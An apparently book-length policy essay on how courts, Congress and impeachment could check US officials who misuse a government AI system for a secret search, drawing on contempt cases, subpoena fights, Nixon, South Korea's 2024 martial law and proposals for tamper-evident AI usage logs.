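Daily fines work well against companies. A judge once set fines of $150,000 a day for IBM, about 5% of its average daily earnings, and the company apparently complied. Fines have also worked against state governments. Pennsylvania's welfare department, for example, paid more than $1.2 million that it never got back. If a judge fined a federal agency, the government would claim sovereign immunity, and the Supreme Court has never decided whether that defense would succeed. A judge could fine the official personally instead, but the government would normally pay the fine, as it does with damages, unless the judge forbade it.

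Even small fines can have an effect. In February 2026 a Minnesota judge held a government lawyer in civil contempt and set a fine of $500 a day until ICE returned a released man's identity papers. The man got them back within days. The state's chief federal prosecutor called the ruling a "lawless abuse of judicial power" (De La Hoz 2026, *Judges Have One Defense Against Trump They (Mostly) Haven’t Used Yet*). He had a point about fairness, though not about the law, because the lawyer did not have the papers.

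A court can also bypass a disobedient official. Under Rule 70 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a judge can appoint someone else to do what a party refuses to do, at that party's expense. This works for signing a deed or transferring a record. It would be much harder with a government AI system, because the person appointed would need passwords, technical help and probably a security clearance.

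Judges can also rule against the government on the point in dispute. If the aides refused to hand over the system's logs, a judge might presume that they had searched the critic's records. Parrillo notes that the agency may ignore this ruling too. Such a ruling would still help a critic whom prosecutors had charged, because a judge can dismiss the case without anyone's cooperation.

Government lawyers also risk losing their licences. State authorities can suspend or disbar them for misleading a court, and the president cannot undo that discipline with a pardon. This risk may be why department lawyers warned the agencies so quickly on the night of the flights. But discipline takes years and reaches only lawyers. It also works badly if the president rewards those who gave the disputed advice (Bove is now a federal appeals judge), or if senior officials keep honest lawyers uninformed, as happened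 that night.

The vendor would be the easiest party to pressure. An injunction also binds anyone who knows about it and actively helps a defendant break it, so a company that kept running the search after learning of the order would be in contempt. A judge could increase its fines until it stopped. One court fined a Russian investment group $100,000 a day, set to double every month, and the group complied within two weeks. This pressure would fail if the government ran the model on its own computers without the company's help.

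## Congressional subpoenas and contempt

A committee of Congress can investigate whenever it chooses, while courts have to wait for someone to bring a case. The committee can issue subpoenas, which are orders to testify or hand over documents. If the vendor's engineer told a committee about the secret search, the committee could subpoena the system's logs from the vendor, data-sharing records from the agencies and testimony from the aides.

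In the House, most committee chairs can issue subpoenas on their own, so in practice the power belongs to the majority party. Republicans held both chambers in the first two years of Trump's second term, and violence by immigration agents received little congressional oversight, as NPR's *Back in the majority, Democrats have plans for a long list* (2026) notes. A 1928 law lets any seven members of the House Oversight Committee request information from an agency, but it is unclear whether they can enforce the request in court.

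### What a subpoena can demand

Congress investigates in order to legislate, so every subpoena needs a legislative purpose, and committees may not act as prosecutors. In *Watkins v. United States* (1957), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a union organiser who had refused to name former communists, and wrote that Congress has no power "to expose for the sake of exposure".

The legislative-purpose test is usually easy to pass. A committee does not need a pending bill, and the Supreme Court held in *Eastland v. United States Servicemen's Fund* (1975) that bad motives do not invalidate a subpoena that has a legislative purpose. A committee considering a law on government use of AI would have an obvious reason to ask how officials were using it.

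Executive privilege, which lets a president withhold confidential discussions with his advisers, is a bigger obstacle. In 1973 a Senate committee subpoenaed five of Richard Nixon's White House tapes. The D.C. Circuit refused to enforce the subpoena in 1974 because the committee had not shown that the tapes were "demonstrably critical" to its work. The same court held in 1997 that the privilege for presidential communications covers White House advisers but not staff at other agencies. The vendor's invoices and the agencies' records should therefore be easier to get than the aides' instructions to the system, which the White House could describe as part of advising the president.

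A stricter test applies to the president's personal papers. In 2019 three House committees subpoenaed Trump's accountants, Mazars, and two banks for his financial records. In *Trump v. Mazars* (2020), the Supreme Court told lower courts to weigh four things:

- whether Congress really needs the president's papers, or could get the information elsewhere
- whether the subpoena is no broader than necessary
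- how strong Congress's evidence of a legislative purpose is
- how heavily the subpoena would burden the president

Mazars began handing over documents in September 2022, nearly three and a half years after the first subpoena and well after Trump had left office. The president's lawyers would probably ask judges to apply the same test to the vendor's records of an official programme, even though those records are not the president's personal papers.

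### Asking the Justice Department to prosecute

Willfully defying a congressional subpoena has been a crime since 1857. The penalty is one to twelve months in jail and a fine of up to $100,000. The committee and then the full chamber vote to hold the witness in contempt and refer the case to the US attorney in Washington, who has a statutory "duty" to take it to a grand jury.

The Justice Department does not accept that it must take a contempt case to a grand jury when an official withholds evidence on the president's orders. In 1982 the House held Anne Gorsuch, the head of the Environmental Protection Agency, in contempt, and the US attorney did not take her case to a grand jury while the dispute continued. Theodore Olson defended the department's position in a 1984 legal opinion that the department still follows. An independent counsel later investigated Olson over his testimony about the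 dispute.

The table lists the current and former executive officials whom the House referred for prosecution between 2008 and 2024.

| House vote | Person | Investigation | Who held the White House | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2008 | Harriet Miers, Joshua Bolten | Firing of federal prosecutors | Their own side | No charges |
| June 2012 | Eric Holder | Guns that reached Mexican cartels | His own side | No charges |
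| May 2014 | Lois Lerner | Tax agency's treatment of conservative groups | The administration she had served | No charges |
| July 2019 | William Barr, Wilbur Ross | Citizenship question in the census | Their own side | No charges |
| October 2021 | Steve Bannon | Capitol attack | The other party | Convicted, four months in prison |
| December 2021 | Mark Meadows | Capitol attack | The other party | No charges |
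| April 2022 | Peter Navarro | Capitol attack | The other party | Convicted, four months in prison |
| April 2022 | Dan Scavino | Capitol attack | The other party | No charges |
| June 2024 | Merrick Garland | Recording of Joe Biden's interview with a special counsel | His own side | No charges |

Prosecutors charged none of the seven people who had served the administration in power, but charged two of the four whose party had lost the White House. Party does not fully explain the difference, because Lerner had invoked her right not to incriminate herself, and Meadows gave the committee thousands of messages before he stopped cooperating, whereas Bannon and Navarro refused outright. But the threat of prosecution is clearly more credible against people out of power. In early 2026 Bill and Hillary Clinton agreed to testify about the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein shortly before the House was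 due to vote on holding them in contempt.

Since Trump's return, the Justice Department has stopped defending both convictions. In April 2026 the Supreme Court set aside the appeals ruling against Bannon at his and the department's joint request, according to Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Clears Path for DOJ to Erase Bannon Conviction* (2026). In August, Judge Carl Nichols, a Trump appointee, refused to dismiss the case because prosecutors had not properly explained why they wanted it dismissed, according to Associated Press' *Judge, for now, refuses to dismiss Steve Bannon's conviction* (2026). Prosecutors asked again on 5 November, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ moves to wipe out MAGA ally's contempt conviction* (2026).

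Navarro, who works in the White House again, lost his appeal in July. Roll Call's *Appeals court upholds contempt of Congress conviction for Navarro* (2026) reports that the D.C. Circuit found no evidence that Trump had invoked executive privilege for him, which only a president or someone he designates can do. Navarro asked the Supreme Court in October to review the case.

Bannon and Navarro have already served their sentences, so dismissing their cases would be largely symbolic for them, but future witnesses would see that loyalty to the president can get a case dismissed. A later administration could charge an aide who defied a subpoena in 2027, unless the president had pardoned him first.

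### Suing to enforce a subpoena

The House has its own lawyers and can ask a judge to order a witness to comply. This table follows three of its best-known suits over subpoenas to senior officials:

| Case | Subpoena | Lawsuit | Main ruling for the House | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miers | June 2007 | March 2008 | July 2008 | Testified in June 2009 |
| Holder | October 2011 | August 2012 | January 2016 | Settled in 2019 |
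| McGahn | April 2019 | August 2019 | November 2019 | Testified in June 2021 |

When the House subpoenaed Harriet Miers, George W. Bush's former White House counsel, the administration argued that a president's close advisers are immune from congressional subpoenas and need not even appear. Judge John Bates rejected this argument, but an appeals court suspended his order because the House's term was about to end and the subpoena would expire with it.

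The case against Eric Holder, Barack Obama's attorney general, concerned documents about a failed operation against gun smugglers. Most of the delay occurred in the trial court.

Don McGahn, Trump's first White House counsel, witnessed Trump's efforts to limit the Mueller investigation. The House sued to enforce a subpoena for his testimony, and Judge Ketanji Brown Jackson ordered him to appear. An appeals panel held that the House lacked standing, but the full D.C. Circuit reversed that decision 7–2. The panel then held that no law gave the House a right to sue. The parties settled before the full court could review that ruling, so it is still unsettled whether the House has a right to sue to enforce its subpoenas.

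All three disputes ended only after a new president had taken office. If a committee subpoenaed an aide in late January 2027 and the case took as long as McGahn's, the aide would testify in March 2029, about six weeks after Trump's term ends.

Congress could shorten these cases by statute. The failed Protecting Our Democracy Act would have confirmed Congress's right to bring them and required courts to expedite them. An existing law lets the Senate sue to enforce its subpoenas, but not against executive officials who refuse to comply on official grounds.

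A private vendor would probably comply sooner, but the administration could sue to stop it. In 1976 a House subcommittee subpoenaed AT&T for the FBI's requests for help with warrantless wiretaps. AT&T was willing to comply, so the Justice Department took it to court, citing national security. The D.C. Circuit first told the two branches to negotiate, then in 1977 set up a procedure that let congressional staff check a sample of the documents.

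### Arrests by Congress itself

Inherent contempt is the power of either house to punish or detain a defiant witness itself, without prosecutors or a prior court order. The chamber votes to have the sergeant-at-arms, who is its chief security officer, arrest the witness and bring him in to explain himself. It can then vote to hold him until he complies. He can ask a federal judge to review his detention.

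In 1924 the Senate was investigating why Attorney General Harry Daugherty had failed to prosecute wrongdoers, including those involved in the Teapot Dome oil-lease scandal. His brother Mally, who ran a bank in Ohio, ignored two subpoenas, and John McGrain, a deputy sergeant-at-arms, arrested him. A lower court freed Mally, but the Supreme Court upheld the arrest in *McGrain v. Daugherty* (1927), reasoning that Congress cannot legislate well without information and that people often withhold it unless forced.

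The last case came in the 1930s, during an inquiry into airmail contracts. William MacCracken, a lawyer for airlines, let clients take subpoenaed papers from his files, and one client tore some up. The Senate sentenced him to ten days in jail. MacCracken argued that the Senate could detain people only to make them comply, and that compliance was no longer possible. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed in *Jurney v. MacCracken* (1935). Under that ruling, an aide who deleted an AI system's logs after Congress subpoenaed them could be punished even though the logs could no longer be produced.

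Craig (2026) argues in *Congress Must Assert Enforceable Powers to Check a Rogue Executive* that the new Democratic majorities should consider inherent contempt, along with the power of the purse and impeachment, because the Justice Department will not act. Inherent contempt is the quickest method in theory, since a single chamber could vote and make an arrest within days.

The arrest could turn violent, because senior officials have armed federal guards who might confront the Capitol's police. The Justice Department might try to prosecute the arresting officers, since Olson concluded in his 1984 opinion that Congress could not use inherent contempt against an official who withheld evidence on the president's orders. The officers could also be sued. In *Kilbourn v. Thompson* (1881), the Supreme Court let a witness whom the House had wrongly jailed sue the sergeant-at-arms, though not the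 members who had voted to jail him.

Congress could also abuse its contempt power. In 1916 the House had a federal prosecutor, Snowden Marshall, arrested for writing an insulting letter about a subcommittee. The Supreme Court freed him because an insult does not obstruct Congress's work. A future majority could use the same power against its enemies, and judges would be their main protection.

Fines would avoid a physical confrontation. In 2020 Representative Ted Lieu proposed House rules that would allow fines of up to $100,000. In 2024 Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican, tried to fine Merrick Garland $10,000 a day over the Biden recording, but the House rejected her resolution 210–204, with a few Republicans voting against it.

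Supporters of fines cite *Anderson v. Dunn* (1821), in which the Supreme Court limited each house to "the least possible power adequate to the end proposed". They reason that if Congress may jail a witness, it may impose a milder penalty. But fines against officials would be hard to collect because the Treasury, which pays their salaries, answers to the president. The House would probably have to sue for the money, causing the delay that inherent contempt is meant to avoid. An arrest or a fine would be more practical against the vendor's chief executive, who has no federal bodyguards.

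### The warnings of November 2026

Democrats won both chambers on 3 November 2026 and take control in January. Robert Garcia, who is expected to chair the House Oversight Committee, responded, "LAWYER UP". On 9 November the White House counsel, Will Scharf, wrote to him that threats meant to deter people from public service, or demands meant merely to frighten, "may cross the line into blatant criminality". *White House confronts Democrats over planned probes, claiming possible 'criminality'* (Associated Press, 2026) describes the letter and the replies. *White House Lawyers Warn Congress* (Executive Watch, 2026) quotes Scharf's prediction that Democrats would use inquiries "to harass and aggrandize".

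Two days after Scharf's letter, Aaron Reitz, the US attorney for southern Texas, told Senator Richard Blumenthal to preserve all records of his investigations. Blumenthal, who is in line to chair a Senate investigative committee, had written in October to donors to Trump's White House ballroom. Reitz accused the senator of intending to deprive citizens of their constitutional rights.

Garcia answered that Congress is "a coequal branch of government", and Blumenthal said he "will not be intimidated". Hakeem Jeffries, probably the next speaker of the House, told the White House to "consult the Constitution". Attorney General Todd Blanche had told CNN that there "could be" a crime to investigate if Democrats' rhetoric became threatening. He later softened his position, saying the Justice Department would keep working with Congress.

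*Trump's DOJ Is Already Working to Undermine Congressional Oversight* (Shorman 2026) reports that most legal experts think the threats are empty. The Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause provides that nobody may question members "in any other Place" about what they say or do as legislators. *Eastland* applied this protection to issuing subpoenas. The clause also covers aides who help with legislative work. Prosecutors may not use legislative acts as evidence against a member, so a prosecutor who charged Garcia over a subpoena could not show the subpoena to the jury.

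The protection does not cover press releases or social media posts, though the First Amendment protects most of those. Courts have been less consistent about whether it covers informal fact-finding, which may be why Reitz chose a letter that Blumenthal had sent before he had the power to issue subpoenas. The clause also does not excuse violence. In 2025 the Justice Department charged Representative LaMonica McIver with assaulting officers during a visit to an immigration detention centre, and that November a trial judge refused to dismiss the main charges. She denies wrongdoing.

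The letters may matter more in civil cases. Shorman reads them as a preview of how the administration will resist subpoenas, by arguing that Democrats want revenge and have no "legitimate legislative purpose". The administration's lawyers can quote Garcia's "lawyer up" to support that argument. Under *Eastland* it should usually fail, but an official can make it at every stage of a lawsuit and benefit from the delay even if he loses. A committee that explained which AI law it was considering, and why it needed each record, would be harder to delay.

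### Withholding money

Much of the government's funding lapses each year unless both chambers renew it. Either chamber can therefore refuse to fund an agency that defies a subpoena, and the president cannot veto a refusal.

Withholding appropriations is a blunt tool because a shutdown hurts people who have nothing to do with the dispute. The shutdown in autumn 2025 lasted 43 days. Withholding money also has less effect on agencies that still have funds from earlier years. In July 2025, for example, Congress gave ICE about $75 billion that it can use until September 2029. An AI search costs so little that officials could probably pay for it out of almost any agency's budget.

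Narrower conditions on funding can work better. The defence bill that Trump signed in December 2025 withheld a quarter of the defence secretary's travel budget until the Pentagon gave Congress unedited video of strikes on suspected drug boats. Members of both parties voted for the bill, and the president would have had to veto all of it to block the condition.

Spending laws have also long barred the government from paying the salary of any official who stops an employee from talking to Congress. In 2003 the head of Medicare, Thomas Scully, threatened to fire his chief actuary for giving Congress a cost estimate. GAO, Congress's auditor, concluded that the government should not have paid Scully's salary, but the health department disagreed. As with the Antideficiency Act, enforcement depended on the administration acting against its own official.

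GAO can sue over money the president refuses to spend. Under the Impoundment Control Act of 1974, it must first report the withholding to Congress and wait 25 days while Congress is in session. It can then ask a judge to order the funds released. GAO sued only once in the law's first 50 years, in 1975, and the Ford administration released the housing money before the court ruled. GAO's power to sue became more important in September 2025, when the Supreme Court indicated that groups awaiting withheld money probably cannot sue under the Administrative Procedure Act to enforce the 1974 law.

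The administration would argue that GAO cannot bring such a suit. *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) held that GAO's head, whom Congress can remove, may not carry out the laws, and *Slaughter* treats lawsuits for the United States as executive work. GAO could reply that it would be protecting Congress's control of spending. If GAO won that argument, it could sue when a president withheld funds that Congress had set aside for auditing government AI. This power would not stop the secret search, because the problem there is that officials spent money on something illegal.

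### Reading classified AI records

Congressional staff need security clearances, though members do not, and the executive branch investigates applicants and controls most of the documents. A 1947 law, as amended, requires the president to keep the intelligence committees informed and to report illegal intelligence activities promptly. The White House could argue that a search of mortgage files is not an intelligence activity, much as its lawyers argued about the Ukraine call.

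The Senate Intelligence Committee's inquiry into the CIA's torture of prisoners shows how hard it can be for Congress to investigate an executive agency. From 2009, committee staff read more than six million pages on computers in a building the CIA had leased. The agency removed some documents, and its officers secretly searched the part of the network reserved for the committee. The CIA's director apologised in 2014, but the Justice Department charged no one. The committee published a summary that December, nearly six years after the inquiry began.

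The use of an AI system would make the investigation technically harder. The contract would show what the vendor sold but not how the aides used it, so investigators would need the instructions the aides typed, the logs, the names searched and the exact version of the model. Preferably, they would also be able to run the model again in a secure room. They would need experts with security clearances who understood the system. Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, but GAO now has a science and technology team that could help.

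A member who obtained the list of names could make it public at a hearing. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel read from the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, at a subcommittee hearing. The Supreme Court held in *Gravel v. United States* (1972) that prosecutors could not question him or his aide about what happened there. The Senate could still discipline a member who did this, and prosecutors could pursue whoever leaked the list. But the president's critic would learn that the aides had searched for him, which he needs to know to show standing in his own lawsuit.

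## Impeachment

A committee that uncovered the secret search could also recommend removing the officials responsible. Congress can remove them without a prosecutor or judge, and a pardon cannot stop or undo the removal.

### Two votes

The House of Representatives brings the charges, called articles of impeachment. Its Judiciary Committee usually investigates first, and a simple majority of the House can then approve the articles. The Senate holds the trial, with members of the House acting as prosecutors, and the chief justice presides if the accused is the president. Conviction takes two-thirds of the senators present.

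An official convicted by the Senate loses office automatically. The Senate can then vote, by a simple majority, to bar him from federal office for life. It can't fine or jail him, though prosecutors may still charge him. Unless the Senate bars him, a removed official can hold federal office again, and a president could rehire him. The Senate removed a Florida judge, Alcee Hastings, in 1989 without barring him from office. He won a seat in the House three years later and kept it until he died in 2021.

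In England, Parliament impeached the king's ministers but not the king, according to the Congressional Research Service (2019). In the United States, impeachment covers the president, the vice president and "civil Officers", who include judges and cabinet members. It is unclear whether White House aides who only advise the president are civil officers, but an AI vendor's staff are not.

The grounds for impeachment are "Treason, Bribery, or other high Crimes and Misdemeanors". Congress has not limited this to crimes, and the House has impeached two judges for being drunk on the bench. The House could therefore impeach a president over an AI search that no statute forbade. Congress can also judge his official acts and motives, which *Trump v. United States* largely keeps out of criminal trials. The Supreme Court held in *Nixon v. United States* (1993), a case about Judge Walter Nixon, that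 courts will not review how the Senate runs an impeachment trial.

### The record since 1797

The U.S. House of Representatives' *List of Individuals Impeached by the House of Representatives* shows 22 impeachments of 21 people by June 2026: fifteen judges, three presidents (Donald Trump twice), two cabinet secretaries and a senator. The Senate convicted eight of them, all judges, and disqualified three of the eight.

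Judges dominate the list partly because they can serve for life. A president can dismiss an embarrassing cabinet secretary, and voters can replace a president. Still, the Senate has never convicted an executive official. The table gives the closest vote in each case.

| Impeached | Official | Main charge | Closest Senate vote | Votes short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1868 | President Andrew Johnson | Dismissing his war secretary in breach of a statute | 35–19 | 1 |
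| 1876 | William Belknap, war secretary | Taking payments for an appointment | 37–25 | 5 |
| 1998 | President Bill Clinton | Lying under oath, obstructing justice | 50–50 | 17 |
| 2019 | President Donald Trump | Abuse of power, obstructing Congress | 48–52 | 19 |
| 2021 | President Donald Trump | Inciting insurrection | 57–43 | 10 |
| 2024 | Alejandro Mayorkas, homeland security secretary | Refusing to comply with immigration law | None on guilt | – |

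Johnson's case is a good argument for the two-thirds rule. Congress had passed the statute to stop him from dismissing officials without the Senate's consent, and the Supreme Court said in 1926 that it had been unconstitutional. Belknap resigned just before the House voted, and most of the senators who acquitted him thought they could not try someone who had left office. Clinton was tried for lying about an affair with a White House intern. The public was mostly on his side, and Roos says his approval rating peaked at 73%.

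The House impeached Trump in 2019 for pressing Ukraine to investigate Joe Biden and for defying its subpoenas. The Senate voted 51–49 against calling witnesses, and Mitt Romney was the only Republican who voted to convict. The House impeached Trump again in 2021, a week after the attack on the Capitol, with ten Republicans voting in favour. The trial began after he had left office. Seven Republican senators voted to convict, the most ever to vote against a president of their own party. Mitch McConnell, the Senate Republican leader, called Trump "practically and morally responsible" for the attack but voted to acquit, arguing that the Senate could not try a former president. He added that the courts could still hold Trump accountable, but three years later the Supreme Court gave former presidents broad immunity from prosecution for official acts.

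In 2024 the Republican-controlled House impeached Homeland Security Secretary Alejandro Mayorkas by a single vote over his handling of the southern border. The Senate's Democratic majority dismissed the charges as unconstitutional without hearing evidence. A president whose party controls the Senate therefore does not need 34 senators to vote for acquittal, because a simple majority can dismiss the charges before a trial.

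In the latest attempt, in November 2026, Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican, forced a House vote on impeaching Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, for allegedly violating the law that limits military action without Congress's approval (Law360, *Hegseth Faces Renewed House Impeachment Push*). The House ended the effort by voting 211–204 to send the charges to the Judiciary Committee (Kime, 2026, *House Republicans sidestep effort to impeach Hegseth*).

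### Nixon's resignation

The best evidence that impeachment can work is the case against Richard Nixon, even though the full House never voted on it. In July 1974 the Judiciary Committee approved three articles of impeachment. The second accused Nixon of using the tax agency and the FBI against his opponents, which is close to what the aides do with AI in the secret search. Seven of the committee's 17 Republicans supported that article.

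On 5 August 1974, Nixon released one of the White House tapes that the Supreme Court had unanimously ordered him to surrender. In it, he approved a plan to have the CIA obstruct the FBI's Watergate inquiry. Republican leaders told him two days later that he had far fewer than the 34 senators he needed to avoid removal, and he announced his resignation the next day. He also had a financial reason to resign first, since a president loses his pension if the Senate removes him.

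The threat of impeachment worked against Nixon because nearly every other check had worked first. A prosecutor had demanded the tapes, which recorded the president's own words, and the courts had enforced the demand. Nixon's approval rating had also fallen to 24%. Without the tapes, he might well have served out his term. An AI system's logs could be equally damaging if they recorded the president's instructions, but only if someone had kept them and could make the White House hand them over.

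### The arithmetic of conviction

Democrats are expected to hold 260 of the 435 House seats from January 2027 (Stanton, 2026, *Democrats eye sweeping probes of Trump and his allies*). With that many seats, they could impeach the president even if 42 of their members voted against it.

The Democratic caucus will have 56 seats in the Senate, including two held by independents (Hanson, 2026, *Mary Peltola wins Alaska Senate election in final Democratic flip*). If all 100 senators vote, conviction takes 67 votes, so Democrats would need 11 of the 44 Republicans, or one in four. In 2021, one in seven Republican senators voted to convict. If the same proportion did so in the new Senate, six Republicans would vote to convict, for a total of 62 votes.

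Republicans could also help by staying away, because the Constitution requires a two-thirds vote of only the senators present to convict. If 16 Republicans missed the vote, the 56 Democrats would make up exactly two-thirds of the remaining 84 senators. The absent Republicans would avoid a recorded vote against their president, although his supporters would almost certainly see that their absence helped convict him.

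Those supporters are the main obstacle. A senator from a safe Republican state has more to fear from a primary challenger than from a Democrat. Of the ten House Republicans who voted to impeach Trump in 2021, four retired, four lost their primaries and two were re-elected in 2022. At least five of the seven Republican senators who voted to convict him will have left by January. Stanton points out that one of them, Susan Collins, will not be in the new Senate. No party has held 67 seats since the 1960s.

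If conviction required only a simple majority, the Senate would have convicted Johnson, Belknap and, in 2021, Trump. But a party that won both chambers could then remove any president it disliked, as Democrats could in January, and a president could face removal after every bad midterm election. The two-thirds rule is a reasonable protection against that, but it makes impeachment a weak check on a president who keeps his party's loyalty, which a president attempting a power grab would presumably try hard to do.

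### What Democrats plan to do

Hakeem Jeffries, who will probably be speaker, said on 22 November when asked about impeaching members of the administration, "We haven't ruled anything in, and we haven't ruled anything out" (Political Wire's *Hakeem Jeffries Refuses to Rule Out Future Impeachments* (2026)). Shortly after the election, he had said that no Democrat had spoken to him about impeaching Trump, according to ABC News' *Jeffries* (2026).

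According to a CNN account relayed in Political Wire's *Democrats Say Impeaching Trump Isn't Their First Priority* (2026), one Democrat privately tells colleagues that in 2019, closed-door testimony by Trump's former lawyer Michael Cohen took all the headlines just as House Democrats were about to debate an ethics and campaign finance bill they had spent months preparing. Democrats won in 2026 largely on the cost of living and do not want their agenda to be overshadowed again. *Jeffries faces impeachment dilemma if Democrats win back the House* (Solender and Allen, 2026) reported that some Democrats already doubted before the election that another impeachment was worthwhile.

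Cabinet members seem to be more likely targets, and National Journal's *Democrats lay groundwork for a firehose of legislative and investigative efforts* (2026) lists their impeachment as something to expect. Conviction would take the same 67 votes, but a trial would put evidence before the public, and the president might prefer to dismiss a secretary. He would be less likely to dismiss an aide who could testify against him.

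### South Korea's martial law

Impeachment can work much faster, as it did in South Korea. On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol, whose opponents controlled the National Assembly, declared martial law on television and sent soldiers to the Assembly. Lawmakers got past armed soldiers and police and voted to repeal the decree, which forced the cabinet to lift it (Kim 2026, *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*). All 190 members present voted for repeal, about two and a half hours after the declaration.

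The lawmakers could vote partly because many soldiers disobeyed orders. Kwak Jong-keun, who commanded the army's special forces, testified that Yoon ordered him by telephone to break down the doors and drag the lawmakers out. He did not carry out the order. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun of the capital's defence command testified that he received a similar order and told reinforcements to wait on the far side of a bridge. Hong Jang-won, the deputy head of the intelligence service, said he heard a list of politicians to be arrested and did not act on it. Yoon denies ordering anyone to remove or arrest lawmakers, and some of these witnesses had reason to play down their part. But the Constitutional Court accepted the core of their account. It credited the quick end of martial law to citizens who resisted and to soldiers and police who carried out their duties half-heartedly.

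The first attempt to impeach Yoon failed on 7 December because nearly all of his party's lawmakers boycotted the vote. A week later the Assembly impeached him with 204 votes out of 300, four more than the required two-thirds. The opposition had 192 seats, so at least 12 members of his own party must have voted against him. Impeachment suspended his powers at once. On 4 April 2025 the Constitutional Court removed him by eight votes to none.

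### The criminal cases against Yoon

Ordinary prosecutors indicted Yoon in January 2025, making him the first sitting South Korean president to face charges, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years* (2026). A special prosecutor, Cho Eun-suk, took over in June under a law the Assembly had passed. An acting president had vetoed two earlier versions, and the law took effect only after Yoon's rival Lee Jae-myung won the presidency. As in Brazil, the most determined prosecution could not start until the government changed.

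In February 2026 a Seoul court sentenced Yoon to life in prison for leading an insurrection. It held that he had sent the troops to paralyse parliament and arrest leading politicians (The Korea Times' *Special counsel again seeks death penalty for ex-President Yoon over martial law* (2026)). Yoon has appealed, Cho's team wants the death penalty, and the appeals court will rule on 26 January 2027 (EconoTimes' *Seoul High Court Sets Jan. 26, 2027, Ruling in Yoon Appeal* (2026)).

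Yoon's other cases have had mixed results. In July 2026 the Supreme Court upheld a seven-year sentence for offences including bypassing his cabinet and using presidential guards to resist arrest. In November it confirmed his acquittal on a perjury charge, according to The Korea Times' *Supreme Court confirms ex-President Yoon's acquittal in perjury case* (2026). On 4 December an appeals court cut his sentence in a third case from 30 years to 23. He had approved drone flights over North Korea, hoping to provoke a response that would justify martial law, according to The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges* (2026).

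### Which differences mattered

Both countries require a two-thirds vote of a legislative chamber, but at different stages. In South Korea that vote only impeaches and suspends the president, and judges then decide whether to remove him. An American president keeps all his powers during a Senate trial, including command of the armed forces and the power to dismiss witnesses who work for him. South Korean lawmakers also vote on impeachment by secret ballot, which must have made it easier for those 12 members to desert Yoon. South Korea's constitution allows a sitting president to be prosecuted for insurrection, whereas the US Justice Department thinks no sitting president can be prosecuted for anything.

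Impeaching Yoon was also easier because his opponents needed only eight more votes. He had also declared martial law on live television, so nobody had to investigate whether it had happened.

AI-run forces would leave these rules in place but could stop anyone from using them. The Assembly had to meet before it could lift martial law or impeach Yoon. Some soldiers hesitated at the doors or waited across a bridge, but robots ordered to seal the building would have done it unless their makers had built them to refuse such an order. Human reluctance helped again in January 2025, when Yoon's guards blocked the first attempt to arrest him but most of them stood aside at the second, which machines might not have done.

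Prosecutors would also have lost the officers' testimony about Yoon's orders. An AI system's logs could record orders more exactly than a general would remember them, but the president's staff might control the logs.

The drone flights resemble the secret search more than martial law does. A small military unit carried them out in secret about two months before Yoon declared martial law, and no reluctant officer stopped them. Prosecutors charged Yoon over the flights only in November 2025, after his martial law attempt had failed and he had lost office.

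## Writing enforcement into a law on government use of AI

The Senate has never removed a president, so a law on government AI has to work even if the president whose aides broke it stays in office. O'Keefe's proposal of May 2026 is a good base for such a law. Congress would list "Protected Use Cases", the government functions where misuse of AI most threatens the constitutional order. O'Keefe suggests that the list include criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and domestic military deployments. The law would by default forbid agencies to use AI in these functions. To lift the ban for one system, the president would send Congress a description of the model, its safeguards, its test results and its permitted users, and Congress would vote on an ordinary bill.

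Congress could make an approval expire on a set date, or earlier if any of its conditions is broken. O'Keefe would approve testing and development in advance, along with "narrow" AI systems, which are unlikely to replace many civil servants. He also wants Congress to have its own technical office, with separate staff for each party and secure computers for examining classified systems.

A president whose party controls Congress could still get approval for a dangerous system. O'Keefe's proposal is also weak on enforcement, because it provides for civil and criminal penalties but names nobody outside the executive branch who could seek them.

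Suppose the president's aides run their secret search under this law. They don't ask for approval, and if the search leaks, they say they were testing a prototype. O'Keefe warns that Congress must define testing carefully to rule out this excuse. The attorney general neither charges the aides nor sues for penalties, and the president pardons them before he leaves office. The critic never learns that they searched his records, and the law gives him no express right to sue. The ban has made the search plainly illegal, which would help a state prosecutor, but the aides are otherwise as safe as before.

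They could also argue, as Morrison suggests, that Congress may not restrict investigations the president orders. Congress has a good reply, because it has regulated investigative methods for decades. Since 1998, it has also been a crime for the president or his staff to ask the IRS to audit a particular person. A ban on one investigative method should be easier to defend than a rule about whom to investigate.

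### Making the search leave evidence

Most of the remedies fail because nobody outside the White House and the vendor can prove that the search took place. Forethought proposes that Congress require agencies to log their use of AI comprehensively and treat the logs as federal records. It argues that AI systems are in principle easier to audit than people because they write out their reasoning and create records as they work. But government contracts often forbid AI vendors from keeping data, so the vendor may have no records to hand over.

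Officials who control a log could edit it, but software can make the edits detectable. For each new entry, the system calculates a short code from the entry's text and the previous entry's code. If someone changes or deletes an entry, the later codes no longer match. If the system sends its latest code to a court every hour, the court can detect any later change to an old entry. The codes reveal nothing about the contents, so secret material can stay with the agency until a judge asks for it.

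Sending codes to a court takes few resources, and the White House would struggle to claim executive privilege over them. It would have a stronger claim if the law required sending Congress the full logs, including instructions typed by the president's advisers. Forethought also wants software to flag suspicious activity automatically to an oversight body, such as a congressional committee or a court like the one that oversees foreign surveillance. A court is probably legally safer, because judges already supervise some surveillance in secret.

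Because a search might go unlogged, the law should require the agencies' databases to keep their own record of every query, and let judges presume a violation where entries are missing. In court, the logs would show which names the aides entered, when they entered them and which version of the model they used. Federal evidence rules already allow electronic records if a qualified person certifies the process that produced them. The logs would be weaker evidence of who gave the order, since an aide could type in fifty names without recording who chose them. A model's written reasoning is also an unreliable guide to how it reached its answer.

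The critic also has to find out that he appears in the logs. The Wiretap Act normally requires a judge to have the people named in a wiretap order notified within 90 days after the wiretapping ends, though the judge can postpone notice for good cause. An AI law could copy this rule and have the court send the notices, because aides who hid the search would not send them. Notice would alert some real criminals to an investigation. A rule that covered every automated scan would also produce millions of letters, so Congress could limit notice to people whom officials searched for individually. A notice rule would probably survive in court given the wiretap precedent, though the government would press for long delays in national security cases.

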